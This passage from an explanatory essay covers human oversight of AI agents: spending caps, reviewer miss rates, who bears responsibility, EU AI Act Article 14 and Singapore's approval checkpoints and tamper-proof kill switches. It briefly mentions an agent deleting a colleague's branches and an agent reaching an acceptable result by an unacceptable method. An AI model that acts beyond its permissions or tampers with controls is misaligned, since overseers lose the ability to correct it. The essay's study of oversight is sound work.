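Much of this disagreement depends on what "fully autonomous" means. A refund agent with a daily cap of $5,000 pays customers without approval, but people chose the cap and can change it. If the cap holds, even a badly mistaken agent can lose at most $5,000 a day. The case against full autonomy is much stronger for an agent that could shut down a hospital's systems, because failing to catch a single harmful action could be catastrophic. Both an 11% miss rate and the miss rate of a tired human reviewer are too high for that agent.

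Passi and Singh focus on who is responsible for making oversight work. They criticize OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which assured users that "you're always in control". They argue that it is easier for a builder to add a confirmation prompt than to give users a clear account of what the agent has done. Users can then end up in a moral crumple zone, where they are blamed for errors they couldn't catch.

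Passi and Singh therefore hold builders and deployers responsible. Before adopting an agent, a company should secure access to incident records and the right to an independent assessment. It should also agree on what counts as an incident, including cases where the agent gets an acceptable result by an unacceptable method.

A builder could object that it can't know which branches belong to a user's colleague, and that a user who writes "clean up old branches" has contributed to the mistake. Sharing responsibility between several companies can also leave nobody clearly responsible, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem. Passi and Singh's best reply is that they still see users as necessary, and that deployers should settle in advance who has the authority to step in. On this approach, the shop is responsible for the errors the refund clerk missed if she had only ten seconds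 per form, but she shares the responsibility if she had the facts, enough time and the authority to refuse.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the high-risk rules are currently due to start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

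Many agents fall outside these rules. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that shortlists job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that issues refunds for chairs probably would not.

These requirements don't call for a person to approve every step. For example, an applicant-screening agent could hold its rejections until evening, when a recruiter reviews them and can stop the whole batch. This would let her intervene before any rejection takes effect, provided she understands how the agent reached its decisions.

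Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents, because the article assumes that people can follow an agent's behavior in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically possible. Someone has to anticipate what should trigger an automatic shutoff, and a rollback requires a safe state to return to. These problems are serious when an agent's actions take effect immediately in other companies' systems. They matter less when the agent works on a copy or the harness holds its actions, because the company has already created a safe state. A spending cap also works even if nobody predicted why the agent might overspend.

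Singapore's guidance explicitly allows organizations to require human approval for only some actions. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organizations to define approval checkpoints and lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and user-set limits. In a case study of OpenClaw, the authority recommends running kill switches in a separate part of the system that the agent can't tamper with. The Business Times describes guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore that call for financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to risk. A separate Monetary Authority framework covers how firms authorize and record agents' actions and escalate them for human review.

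The European rules are much less demanding about whether oversight happens in practice. Companies that deploy high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act doesn't clearly require them to implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. For example, a recruiter could have a working stop button and the authority to use it, but only 20 minutes each evening to review 400 rejections.
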